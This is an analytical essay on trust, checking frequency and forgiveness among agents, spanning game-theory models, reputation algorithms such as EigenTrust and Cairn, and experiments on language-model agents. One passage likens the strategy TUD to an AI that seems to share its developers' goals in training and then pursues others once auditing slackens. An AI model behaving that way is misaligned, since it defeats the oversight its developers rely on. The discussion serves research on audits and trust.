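Mistakes change this result. TUC misses any slip in a round it doesn't check, which makes it more forgiving without an explicit rule for forgiveness. With a 5 per cent error rate, a truster that checks a quarter of rounds finds its partner's first slip after 80 rounds on average, compared with 20 for one that checks every round. Perret and colleagues found that TUC remained common at this error rate, and that trust-based strategies now raised cooperation in the stag hunt too. In the prisoner's dilemma, their benefit was greatest at error rates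 of 2 to 3 per cent.

Checking 4 per cent of rounds instead of 25 per cent raised cooperation in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game but lowered it in the prisoner's dilemma, where exploitation is more tempting. A designer therefore needs to know the payoffs to choose a good checking frequency.

The model barely covers forgiveness in the sense of regaining trust. After TUC finds a defection, it can cooperate again by playing tit-for-tat, but it never goes back to checking less. Perret and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that letting trust return could increase cooperation, though it might also help exploiters. They expect exploiters would have to cooperate for a long time before each new chance to defect, much like the partner that can defect only every fifth round. They also fixed the number of good rounds TUC requires and how often it checks, so the results do not show which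 values would evolve.

They compare TUD to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues others once the developers stop watching closely. The cost of a check then corresponds to the cost of auditing the system. The comparison makes the incentive problem clear, but the model's percentages don't apply directly to real audits.

### Users who trust or check

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to a relationship between two sides with different roles. Users choose whether to adopt an AI system and how closely to monitor it, while creators choose whether to make it safe. In the main setting, adoption is worth 4 units a round to the creator. It is worth 4 to the user if the system is safe and −0.8 if it is unsafe. Making the system safe lowers the creator's payoff by 0.5.

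Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and some play tit-for-tat. A fourth type starts to trust the system after three safe rounds in a row and then checks it a quarter of the time. A fifth type stops using the system after three unsafe rounds and then checks only a quarter of the time whether it has become safe.

Bashir and colleagues identify three stable outcomes in a large population:

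- Creators make unsafe systems and users don't adopt them. This is stable if unsafe systems harm users.
- Creators make unsafe systems and users adopt them anyway. This is stable if unsafe systems still benefit users somewhat and the penalty for making them is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Creators make safe systems and users adopt them without checking. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

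A large enough penalty can therefore preserve safe adoption even if users don't monitor creators. But it can't create safe adoption where nobody uses the systems, because creators then have no customers to gain and still have to pay for safety.

When the penalty is too small to make safety worthwhile for a creator by itself, a minority of users who check can be enough to do so. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe creator gets 3.9 a round from users who always adopt but only 0.39 from users who monitor, because the monitoring users leave after the first round. A safe creator gets 3.5 from both. If all users either always adopt or monitor, a creator does better by being safe when at least 11 per cent monitor.

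However, each user does better by leaving the checking to others. When all creators are safe, a user who never checks gets a payoff of 4, while one who checks gets less, even though everyone shares the benefit of checking. In the simulations with this small penalty, safe creators took over when each check subtracted little from the user's payoff. When each check subtracted 0.5, safety and monitoring rose and fell in cycles, and when it subtracted 1, creators became unsafe and users stopped adopting.

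Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and creators that learn by trial and error. These learners update at a fixed rate and store a separate value for each strategy, which is one way to make expected value depend on the truster's whole rule. Safe creation persisted at higher monitoring costs among them because their occasional random choices kept some trust-based users in the population. When agents chose at random 10 per cent of the time, 56 per cent of creators remained safe even at a cost of 2 units per check.

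This model's main weakness is that creators are either always safe or always unsafe, so none wins users' trust and then becomes unsafe, as TUD would. The results support easy monitoring and meaningful penalties, but they can't show how often users should check a creator that adapts to them.

### What the two definitions measure

Perret and colleagues measure trust by reduced checking, partly because they object to two common alternatives. Some economic experiments treat a cooperative choice as trust, which makes it impossible to ask whether trust causes cooperation. Other definitions, including V, rely on an agent's internal state, which an observer may be unable to read, as with current language models.

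| | Trust as expected value | Trust as reduced checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it measures | The gain or loss the truster expects next time | How rarely the truster pays to observe its partner |
| Can an outsider observe it? | Only if the truster reveals its estimate | Yes, if the outsider can see the checks |
| Is it separate from cooperation? | Yes, but an outsider may have to infer it from cooperation | Yes, since checking and cooperating are different actions |
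| A partner that is certain to defect | V = −1 | Few checks, as with a trusted partner |

The last row shows that reduced checking does not always indicate trust. Bashir and colleagues' distrustful users also check less, because they have already decided to stay away. An observer therefore has to know whether the truster is still cooperating before treating fewer checks as trust. The observer also has to hold the cost of checking constant, since a truster may check less because that cost has risen. With these precautions, the measure is useful for agents whose estimates nobody can inspect, and *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) applies it to language models.

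How often a truster checks a partner doesn't show how much it stands to gain or lose, so checking frequency can't replace V when a truster chooses between partners. But V can depend on how often the truster checks. At δ = 0.9, a self-interested partner may be worth 2 units a round to a truster that checks 6 per cent of the time, and −1 to one that checks 5 per cent. A truster that stops checking because V is high can therefore cause V to fall.

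### Promise theory

Mark Burgess's promise theory, proposed in 2004, can accommodate both ideas. It describes systems of autonomous agents, which can make promises only about their own behaviour. In *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2006), Bergstra and Burgess define trust as an agent's expectation that another will keep a promise, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. This probability corresponds to p rather than V, and each kind of promise has its own value. They stress that the estimate is subjective, because a truster usually has too little evidence to calculate reliability without making arbitrary choices.

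Burgess later added the effort of watching. *A Promise Theory Perspective on the Role of Intent in Group Dynamics* (2024) borrows terms from physics, treating trust built up from past dealings as potential energy and current scrutiny as "kinetic mistrust". In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), Burgess describes two decisions. The truster first uses its assessment of the partner's trustworthiness to decide whether to deal with it at all, and then decides how often to check. If G is the gap between the effort the truster puts into the arrangement and what it expects the partner to deliver, the rate of checking is

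$$\text{rate} = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(G-\text{accepted risk})}{\rho}},$$

where ρ is a scaling constant. Apart from accepted risk, a gap four times as large doubles the rate of checking. If the gap is no larger than the risk the truster accepts, it doesn't need to check.

Separating assessment from checking is useful, and it solves the problem of the known defector, who fails at the first decision. The square root is harder to justify. Burgess derives it from an analogy with kinetic energy, not from the costs and benefits of checking, and *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) relies on the same kind of argument. The formula also allows a truster to stop checking a partner with a good enough record, which is what TUD needs. The condition f ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ) doesn't include the partner's record, because those checks are meant to keep future defection unprofitable.

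The rate of checking is also different from forgiveness, the rate at which trust changes, but it affects how fast trust changes. A truster that learns only from the rounds it checks revises its trust only in those rounds. With α = 0.2, recovering half of a loss takes 3.1 good checks, or about 12 rounds if the truster checks a quarter of them. A truster that starts at V = 2 with θ = 0 leaves only after finding five defections. At the same rate of checking, it loses about 20 units to a partner that has permanently switched to defecting. If it checks every round after finding the first defection, as TUC does, it loses about 8. If it also uses θ = 1, it loses about 5.

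Trust as expected value can support cooperation with partners that adapt if the truster compares what they deliver with what fair cooperation would yield, estimates their value under its own rule, and keeps checking often enough to make defection unprofitable.

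## Sharing trust among many agents

In a large population, two agents may meet too rarely to learn much about each other. Suppose 100 agents pair up at random in every round, and each punishes only the partners that have defected against it personally. A given pair meets once every 99 rounds on average, so cooperating against grim trigger requires δ ≥ 0.98, or an expected length of about 50 rounds, instead of δ ≥ 1/3. If every agent hears about every defection, δ ≥ 1/3 is enough again, because any later partner can punish the defector.

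Cooperation can emerge even when agents have only partial information about each other. Griffiths and Oren (2023), in *Generosity and the Emergence of Forgiveness in the Donation Game*, cite simulations by Nowak and Sigmund in which nobody made mistakes and cooperation emerged when the chance that a donor knew the recipient's reputation exceeded c/b. A reputation is an estimate of an agent's conduct that others build from reports, and its usefulness depends on what those reports contain and who sends them.

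### Why one agent's value is not another's

Sharing V directly may not help agents that judge the same dealings by different criteria. *Trust Alignment* (Koster, Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer, 2011) gives the example of two agents that have identical dealings with a bicycle seller. One is pleased with the price and condition, while the other gives a bad rating because delivery was slow. Both are honest, but neither rating would help the other agent.

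A careful translation that arrives two days late may still be worth 3 units to one customer and nothing to another whose deadline has passed. The first customer reports a V of 2, and the second relies on this and gets −1.

The simplest remedy is for agents to report outcomes and let each truster apply its own payoffs. If a partner has worked carefully in 60 per cent of its jobs, its V is 0.8 for a customer with b = 3 and −0.28 for one with b = 1.2.

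Another remedy is trust alignment, in which an agent learns to adjust another's ratings by comparing them with its own ratings of the same cases. In an early method by Abdul-Rahman and Hailes, the receiver finds the usual gap between the two sets of ratings and subtracts it from new ones. Suppose two customers know the same careful translators, half of whom deliver late. The relaxed customer rates them all 2, while the customer with deadlines rates the punctual ones 2 and the late ones −1, an average of 0.5. The customer with deadlines therefore learns to subtract 1.5 from the other's ratings, and expects 0.5 from every careful translator, whether punctual or late.

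Later methods avoid this by including evidence, such as whether the job arrived on time, in the translation. In *A Formalization of Trust Alignment*, Koster, Sabater-Mir and Schorlemmer define a report as an evaluation and a description of the interactions behind it. In their example, Alice needs a keynote speaker and Bob trusts Dave because they play racquetball together. From this one case, Alice's software learns that Alice should not trust anyone Bob trusts because of racquetball. Ignoring such recommendations would be safer than reversing them, since good players can also be good speakers.

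Alignment requires interactions that both agents have observed, and strangers in a large population have few of those, so describing outcomes in a shared vocabulary is usually more practical.

### Whose reports to believe

In *Believing others*, Sen (2002) simulated 100 agents that each had 500 packages to deliver and could save time by carrying packages for one another. Selfish agents asked for help but never gave it. When the other agents were quick to help and kept their experiences to themselves, the selfish agents finished sooner whatever their share of the population. Pooling everyone's experiences greatly reduced this advantage.

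Pooling reports gives selfish agents a reason to lie. They can criticise the agents that helped them and praise one another. Sen has each agent count only reports from agents that have given it more help than they have received from it. This rule resisted both individual and coordinated lying, but it assumes that helpful agents are also honest, which Sen acknowledges may be false.

### EigenTrust

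Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, make a similar assumption about file-sharing networks, where some members distribute fake files. Their algorithm weights each member's reports by that member's reputation, which depends on what other members report about it.

Each agent i subtracts its bad outcomes with agent j from its good ones and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides this result by the sum of its results for all agents to get mᵢⱼ, the share of its trust that goes to j. The table lists the net outcomes for three agents, with the shares in brackets.

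| Reporter | About the translator | About the fact-checker | About the summariser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translator | – | 6 (75%) | 2 (25%) |
| Fact-checker | 9 (100%) | – | −3 (0%) |
| Summariser | 5 (50%) | 5 (50%) | – |

Every agent starts with a standing t of 1/3 and passes it on in these shares:

$$t_j \leftarrow \sum_i t_i\, m_{ij}$$

The translator receives all of the fact-checker's third and half of the summariser's third, so its standing rises to 0.50. The fact-checker gets 0.42 and the summariser 0.08. Repeating the step gives 0.46, 0.42 and 0.13, and with further repetitions the standings settle at 0.47, 0.41 and 0.12.

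Suppose the summariser falsely reports that it trusts only the fact-checker. If all three reports counted equally, the translator's score would fall from 0.50 to 0.33. Under EigenTrust it falls only from 0.47 to 0.44, because the summariser's own low score gives its report little weight.

The formula fails if the fact-checker and the summariser vouch only for each other. No trust then flows back to the translator, and its standing falls to zero. To prevent this, EigenTrust gives a fixed weight a to agents that the designer trusts in advance:

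$$t_j \leftarrow (1-a)\sum_i t_i\, m_{ij} + a\,e_j$$

Here eⱼ is agent j's share of this advance trust. If the translator is the only pre-trusted agent and a = 0.2, the translator's standing is 0.20 and the colluders' are 0.42 and 0.38. The colluders still lead because the translator vouches for them. If it stops vouching for both, their standings fall to zero. Pre-trusted agents therefore defeat a group of colluders only if trusted agents don't vouch for any of its members.

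An EigenTrust standing isn't an expected value, because the standings always add up to 1 and a bad history counts the same as no history. Three equally bad agents could each have a standing of 1/3. A truster can still use standings to weight agents' reports. If the translator reports that a fourth agent cooperates 90 per cent of the time, the fact-checker says 80 per cent and the summariser says never, the weighted estimate of p is 0.75 and V is 1.26.

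In simulations with 40 per cent of members in a malicious group, about 87 per cent of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10 per cent with it. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest members' mistakes. Attackers did better by sending genuine files half the time, which raised the share of fakes to 28 per cent in a network where 20 of 73 members were malicious.

Attackers needed fewer genuine uploads when they divided the work. Some sent only genuine files and used the standing they earned to vouch for others that sent only fakes. Together they needed about 400 genuine uploads to cause 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when every attacker sent both. This strategy exploits the assumption that agents that do good work also report honestly. Kamvar and colleagues also acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't stop a member that sends a virus once in every hundred files.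 Such a virus is a rare but large loss, like the payments agent's occasional loss of 30 units.

### Cairn

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, present Cairn, a service where AI agents look up tools, data sources and other agents before using them and rate them afterwards. A rating x runs from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless, and has a weight w of up to 1 for the strength of the evidence. Cairn keeps totals of good evidence, G, and bad evidence, B. When a rating arrives, Cairn first reduces both totals for the time since the last one, halving them every three days, and then updates them:

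$$G \leftarrow G + wx, \qquad B \leftarrow B + w(1-x).$$

The mean score comes from the Beta model with a uniform prior. Cairn then moves it towards 0.5 when evidence is thin, a step that statisticians call shrinkage. With n = G + B,

$$\text{mean} = \frac{G+1}{n+2}, \quad \text{confidence} = \frac{n}{n+3}, \quad \text{composite} = \text{confidence}\times\text{mean} + (1-\text{confidence})\times\tfrac12.$$

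One rating of 0 gives a new agent a mean of 1/3, a confidence of 1/4 and a composite of 0.458. A single report therefore has little effect on the composite, whether it is malicious or a true warning. After three ratings of 0, the composite is 0.35. A truster that used it as p in the donation game would calculate a V of 0.05 and cooperate, whereas the mean of 0.2 gives a V of −0.4. If the reports are honest, the mean is better for estimating V.

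Chard and colleagues tested the scoring method in simulations, using 5 instead of 3 in the confidence formula and averaging 100 runs:

| Behaviour | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Gives wrong answers but rates others honestly | Cairn identifies almost all such agents if others keep using them |
| Rates every other agent 0 | Almost no honest agents flagged while slanderers are a minority, nearly all flagged as they approach half |
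| Works well and gives top ratings only within its own group | Cairn detects the group while it is a minority, but detection collapses beyond that |
| Works well at first, then always badly | Cairn detects 95% within the simulated period and the rest in longer runs |

Cairn relies on an honest majority because it doesn't weight ratings by the rater's standing. The results also depend heavily on how agents choose partners. Detection of agents that always answered wrongly was measured on a scale where 1 means flagging every bad agent and no good ones. It was 1.00 with random choice and 0.94 when better-rated agents were more likely to be chosen. Detection fell to 0.07 when agents used only partners above a fixed score and confidence, because bad agents got too little work to build up a bad record.

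Warnings are also harder to find than praise. When Chard and colleagues searched Cairn's real records by task, tools and data sources with mostly negative ratings appeared in the top five results in 34 per cent of the searches where they were the right match, compared with 72 per cent for the others. An agent therefore shouldn't assume a tool is safe just because a search returns no complaints.

### Forgiving as a group

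A group can forgive in its records, by not counting a defection against an agent, or in its actions, by cooperating with an agent despite its bad record. Griffiths and Oren compared both in a donation game where each donation gave the recipient 1 point of payoff and took 0.1 from the donor. In each generation, 300 random pairs formed among 100 agents, and one agent in each pair decided whether to donate. Others saw the decision with a probability of 80, 90 or 100 per cent, then raised or lowered the donor's score by one point on a scale from −5 to +5. An agent donated if the recipient's score was at or above the agent's own threshold, and agents with higher payoffs had more offspring. Each setting had 100 runs of 100,000 generations.

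Griffiths and Oren tested two kinds of noise at rates from 0 to 20 per cent. A donation could fail, or an observer could mistake a donation for a refusal or a refusal for a donation. Mistaken observations reduced payoffs more than failed donations did.

They then added two kinds of leniency. Generosity was the same for everyone, a fixed chance of 1 to 5 per cent of overlooking a refusal or donating to an agent with a low score. Forgiveness was an individual trait f that offspring inherited, and it depended on the other agent's score s:

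$$\text{probability of forgiving} = e^{(s-5)/f}$$

Under the most forgiving strategy (f = 1.67), an agent with a score of 3 had a 30 per cent chance of forgiveness. The chance was 5 per cent at a score of 0 and less than 1 per cent at −3.

Forgiving in actions raised average payoffs moderately. Forgiving in records had a negligible effect when observers saw 80 per cent of decisions, and helped somewhat when they saw more. Both did worse than 5 per cent generosity, which surprised Griffiths and Oren. They suggest that agents almost never forgave those with negative scores. Natural selection may also have worked against forgiveness, since an agent that forgives bears the full loss from donating while others benefit. Generosity was a fixed rule, so it wasn't subject to selection.

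In earlier work by Schmid and colleagues, which used only "good" and "bad" reputations, generosity in records reduced cooperation. On the eleven-point scale it increased cooperation, though generosity in actions was still better. Cooperation is unusually easy when the benefit is ten times the cost, so these rankings may not hold at b = 3 and c = 1. Still, they suggest that a group should keep accurate records and act on them leniently.

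### Exclusion and return

If an agent wrongs another and loses its trust, it can still work for others. But a shared record can exclude it everywhere at once, and it then has no way to show that it has improved.

Trusters lose less on trial jobs when they share results. If 100 trusters each test an unreformed defector every 20 rounds, they lose 5 units a round in total. If they share results, one test every 20 rounds is enough, and the total loss is 0.05 units a round. Each truster would rather leave the test to somebody else, so the selection rule has to assign some tests at random.

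Forgetting can also let an offender return, depending on what the system forgets. In Cairn, old evidence fades and the score drifts back to 0.5. For an agent whose bad ratings all arrived on one day and who has had none since, the waiting times are:

| Bad ratings | Days until the mean passes 1/3 | Days until the composite passes 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 20 | 15 |

A record ten times worse keeps an offender out for only ten more days. An offender that hasn't changed can defect again once it is let back in, and if trusters use the mean, one new bad rating keeps it out for only about three more days. Chard and colleagues observed this cycle in their simulations.

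*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, shrinks all the evidence about an agent, including the prior, by the same proportion. An inactive agent's score therefore stays the same but becomes less certain. An agent with a score of 1/12 would never become acceptable by waiting, but once its evidence had shrunk to a tenth of its original amount, one good job would raise its score to 0.5. This is safer than Cairn's drift, provided someone gives the agent that job.

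*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recommends keeping the full history and comparing recent with long-term behaviour, which can reveal an agent that repeatedly builds a reputation and then exploits it. It also argues that the rate of forgetting should depend on the setting. A three-day half-life may be reasonable for a web service that breaks and gets repaired, but a translator that gets one job a month would always appear to have almost no track record.

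### New names

An offender can also escape a shared record by returning under a new name, which benefits it whenever newcomers start with more trust than it has left.

Suppose agents always cooperate with a partner in good standing, but cooperate with a newcomer only with probability g. One good round gives the newcomer good standing. An agent that defects saves c now. If it then changes its name, it loses (1 − g)b on average in the next round, so defecting doesn't pay if

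$$\delta\,(1-g)\,b \ge c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad g \le 1-\frac{c}{\delta b}.$$

A group can't tell a newcomer from a defector with a new name, so the same limit on generosity applies to both. At δ = 0.9, g can be at most 63 per cent.

Starting trust therefore has to be quite low. If trusters' probability of cooperating falls by 1/9 for each unit of trust below 2, they would cooperate with 83 per cent of newcomers at a starting V of 0.5. An agent that defected and changed its name in every round would then average 2.5 units, compared with 2 for an honest agent in good standing.

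By the same reasoning, a group should let offenders recover trust at least as quickly as newcomers can earn it. If recovering is harder than starting over under a new name, the penalty falls only on agents that keep their names, including honest ones that made a mistake.

This protection harms honest newcomers, who each lose at least c/δ on average in their first round. That loss is 1.1 of a possible 20 units at δ = 0.9 and 2 of a possible 4 at δ = 0.5, so distrusting newcomers does a lot of harm in a population where agents don't stay long.

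*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In its model, established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway to "pay their dues". With b = 2, c = 1 and a tenth of players leaving each round, this equilibrium achieves about 95 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. No other equilibrium does appreciably better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. Starting newcomers on low-stakes work, as *Deliberative Curation* does, is less efficient in this model because the lost value doesn't go to anyone.

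EigenTrust gives newcomers a standing of 0, so members can't raise their standing by taking a new name. It also directs 10 per cent of downloads to members with no standing, so that newcomers can prove themselves. In a Sybil attack, an attacker can create thousands of identities, take most of those downloads and crowd out honest newcomers. The same attack could give the attacker the majority of raters that defeats Cairn. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new member solve a puzzle that computers can't, but this would also keep out honest members that are software.

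An entry fee would deter name changes and let the group trust newcomers immediately. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich agents may exclude poor ones. They prefer an intermediary that gives each participant only one identifier per community. The intermediary can use a blind signature, a cryptographic technique, to certify an identifier without learning which participant uses it.

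If names are permanent in this way, the group can trust newcomers fully and punish an offender for just one round, and cooperation is still nearly complete. The group can forgive this quickly because an offender can't escape its record by taking a new name.

Trust as expected value can support cooperation among many agents if they share outcomes that each can value for itself, limit the influence of dishonest reporters, and make changing names no better for an offender than earning back trust under its old name.

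## What experiments with language-model agents show

In most of the models so far, a designer writes the rule for revising an agent's trust. A language-model agent has no such rule unless someone adds one, but it may still behave as if it held a trust estimate for each partner that falls after a violation and recovers with good conduct. Several studies from 2026 look for this pattern in the agents' choices.

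### An escape room where checking costs a coin

*Trust Between AI Agents* (June 2026) reports the most direct test, which measures trust by reduced checking. Four agents play a series of escape-room games. The password has four parts, and each agent holds the arithmetic puzzle for one part. An agent can see who has endorsed an answer for each of the other parts, but not the answer itself.

Each agent starts a game with four coins. In every round it can pass, pay one coin to solve a teammate's puzzle itself, or volunteer a full password. A correct password frees all surviving agents, who keep their remaining coins as their score. A wrong password kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random.

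Three of the agents run on the same language model. A script controls the fourth, including when it gives wrong answers. The other three never see these errors directly and have to infer them when two answers to a puzzle conflict or a volunteer dies.

Some models check far more than others regardless of what their partners do. The experiment therefore compares each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but keeps no memory of earlier games, and measures trust as the change in checking from that baseline. The table shows the combined number of checks per game by the three language-model agents in games where the scripted partner was right.

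| Model | Without memory | Partner always reliable | Change | Partner failed once, in game 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

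With a reliable partner, the four more capable models checked roughly 60 to 85 per cent less than they did without memory. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. The drop for GPT-5.4-mini is doubtful, because the paper's main text reports it as statistically significant and its appendix does not.

These totals include checks on every teammate, so they don't measure trust in the scripted partner alone. All the models tend to start with the first two puzzles, while the scripted partner always holds the fourth. Multiplying each total by the reported share of checks aimed at the fourth puzzle gives an estimate of checks on that partner. For Opus, this falls from about 1.2 checks a game without memory to 0.16 with a reliable partner. It falls from 0.20 to 0.06 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.08 to 0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so about 95 per cent of the fall in these two models' totals came from fewer checks on other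 teammates. The two models may have come to trust the whole team, or learned that a quick routine wins the game.

### After a failure

After their partner gave one wrong answer in the first game, Opus and GPT-5.1 checked more than they did with a partner that never failed, but less than they did without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as much as it did without memory. Sonnet's total amount of checking didn't change.

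A low total number of checks can hide distrust of one partner. After the failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its checks at the scripted partner, compared with 7 per cent without memory. It checked this partner about 0.56 times a game instead of 0.20, so it trusted the partner less than it trusted a stranger, even though it checked less overall. Gemini 3.1 Pro also concentrated its checks on the partner that had failed. The Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, as if they held one estimate for everybody.

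The timing of failures mattered too. For the Claude models, the totals and shares give these numbers of checks aimed at the scripted partner per game, again counting only games where it was right:

| Games in which the partner failed | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 1.22 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.69 | 1.11 |
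| No memory of earlier games | 1.18 | 1.25 |

Two failures in a row at the start made both models check the partner about as often as they would a stranger. Two failures four games apart had less effect on Opus and none on Sonnet. Consecutive failures did not always have a larger effect on Opus, which checked less after failures in games 4 and 5 than after failures in games 1 and 5. This is partly because the average for games 4 and 5 covers nine games, three of which came before the first failure.

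The fixed-rate rule can't explain the effect of clustering, because under that rule each defection adds the same total shortfall no matter when it happens. A truster that expects partners to switch between careful and careless modes would show this effect, since two failures in a row suggest a switch. *Trust Between AI Agents* offers a different explanation. The agents carry a written summary from game to game, and adjacent failures are easier to sum up as unreliability than scattered ones.

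### Estimating a rate of recovery

The paper also reports that trust recovers more slowly than it forms, which would match the asymmetric models, but it fits no rate to either process. One way to do so is to let m₁ be the number of checks in the first reliable game after a failure, m∞ the level at which checking finally settles, and ρ the share of the remaining gap that closes with each game:

$$m_t = m_\infty + (m_1 - m_\infty)(1-\rho)^{t-1}.$$

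The half-life of recovery then follows from ρ in the same way as from α. Fitting the same curve to the games in which trust first forms would show whether trust recovers more slowly than it forms. Games within a run depend on one another, so the margins of error should come from resampling whole runs.

The averages in the paper aren't enough to show how quickly Opus's trust recovered. Opus averaged 2.11 checks a game over the ten reliable games that followed one early failure. Its checking could have started at the memoryless level of 4.86 and fallen towards 1.33 with a half-life of 1.2 games. It could also have fallen from 4.86 towards zero with a half-life of 3 games, or stayed at 2.11 throughout without recovering. The game-by-game logs are public, so somebody could find out which is closest.

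Even the logs would allow only a rough estimate of how trust recovers. When the partner fails in game 1, the agents have no trust to lose yet, so their trust then forms slowly rather than recovering. Only the schedule with failures in games 4 and 5 breaks trust that has already formed, and it leaves six reliable games in each of ten runs. The baseline with a reliable partner comes from five runs per model.

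### What the checks leave open

A recovery rate for checking would still not be a recovery rate for V. Suppose an agent with four coins thinks its partner's answer is right with probability p and has no other doubts. Volunteering at once is worth 4p coins on average. Checking first leaves it with 3 coins, so it should skip the check if p is above 0.75. But checking takes a round, and if nobody volunteers in that round, the agent has a one in four chance of dying. That lowers the value of checking to 2.25 coins, so the agent should skip it if p is above 0.56.

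An agent that never checks might therefore put p at 0.6 or at 0.99, and we can't tell which from its behavior. The experiment used only one price for checking. Varying the price would help because, leaving aside the danger of delay, a rational agent that is indifferent to checking at a price of k coins must put p at 1 − k/4.

Delay also explains how constant checkers fail. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 0.69 and 1.17 coins per agent per game, the worst result under every schedule of failures, while GPT-5.1 scored between 2.60 and 3.80, the best. In runs where the partner failed at some point, 99 per cent of deaths among the Flash agents happened because nobody volunteered, and 1 per cent because an agent volunteered a wrong password.

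This finding supports the claim that mandatory checking can do harm where waiting is dangerous, but it rests on one model in a game where somebody dies in every round of hesitation. Forming little trust was not in itself the problem. GPT-5.4-mini also formed little trust, but because it checked little from the start, it scored 3.44 with a reliable partner, more than either Claude model.

### Holding an estimate and acting on it

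An experimenter can tell whether an agent checks too much only by knowing what each check is worth. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the expected cost of every action. In each scenario, a model decides three times in a row whether to rely on, test or help an imperfect partner. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97 per cent of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 5 in 62 per cent and Qwen3.8 27B in 57 per cent.

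Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories that differed in the evidence about the partner. Sonnet 5 was right to change or keep its choice in all 36 pairs, but it picked the best action for both histories in only 86 per cent of them. In one pair, a basic contract was best after the partner had succeeded and a performance contract was best after it had failed. Sonnet 5 was rightly more cautious after the failure, but it was too cautious in both cases, choosing a performance contract after the success and a guaranteed contract after the failure.

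Buying a test was a poor sign of good judgement. Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of the 32 scenarios where a test was not worth its price. Six of the seven models bought one such test, which cost 0.30 and reduced expected losses by 0.046. Giving the models the correct probabilities did not reliably help. With them, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones.

In negotiation experiments by Sarker and colleagues, agents that received trust scores but no advice on using them did not reach agreement significantly more often than agents without scores. In one of the two settings, giving Grok 4.1 Fast instructions for using the same scores raised its agreement rate by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. The instructions brought no reliable gain when the scores were random or all equal, so the agents needed both informative scores and instructions for using them.

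### Forgiveness as a direction inside a model

Another approach is to look for forgiveness inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) searched the activations of a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B, for a direction that corresponds to forgiveness.

They described the trait as giving second chances and being willing to restore trust. They then had the model answer 50 questions under instructions that favoured forgiveness, and again under instructions that favoured accountability and caution. A second language model rated the answers, and Sun and Zhang kept the pairs with a clear contrast. The average difference in activations between forgiving and unforgiving answers, x, is the forgiveness vector. To steer the model, they added a multiple of x to the activations at layer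 20 of 28 while it wrote:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \beta x.$$

A positive β should make the model more forgiving. The experiments covered values from −3 to 3 in eight short scenarios. In two of them, the model decides how much of 100 dollars to send to a partner that previously kept everything, and the scenarios differ only in whether the partner apologised. Three others continue a prisoner's dilemma after a defection followed by no apology, an apology, or two rounds of renewed cooperation. The other three involve paying to punish a partner that took too much, choosing between partners, and dividing money between partners.

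Positive steering made the answers sound more forgiving in every scenario, according to the language model that rated them. But the steered model's decisions became *less* forgiving in the trust games, the punishment game and the choice of partner. With strong steering, it sent about 30 dollars and its answers described rebuilding confidence carefully, whereas without steering its answers tended more to express sympathy for the partner and discuss the possible profit.

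The vector therefore seems to capture a way of talking about forgiveness better than a tendency to forgive. Some of the scenarios are also poor tests of forgiveness. In the division game, one partner has never returned anything, so sending it money probably loses money. And because the model makes only one decision in each scenario, steering can't show how fast its trust would recover.

Sun and Zhang built one set of vectors for the model's own behaviour and another for what it expects of others. The expectation vectors changed its predictions about other agents more than the behaviour vectors did. This is some evidence that the model represents "I am forgiving" and "others are forgiving" partly separately, as the two definitions require. But the expectation vectors describe people in general, while V is specific to one partner.

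### A betrayal and a concession

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports the experiment that looks most like a trust variable falling and recovering. Two agents running on Gemini Pro play a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price for both. An agent that produces x₁ while its partner produces x₂ earns x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). If both maximise only their own profit, each produces 5 and earns 25, but if both limit production to 3.75, each earns 28.1.

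Yao and colleagues assume that an agent acts as if it valued its own profit plus θ times its partner's, minus a penalty for unequal output with weight γ. Their θ, which they call trust, is not the threshold θ used elsewhere. An agent that chooses the best output under these assumptions satisfies

$$15 - 2x_1 - x_2 - \theta x_2 - \gamma\,(x_1 - x_2) = 0.$$

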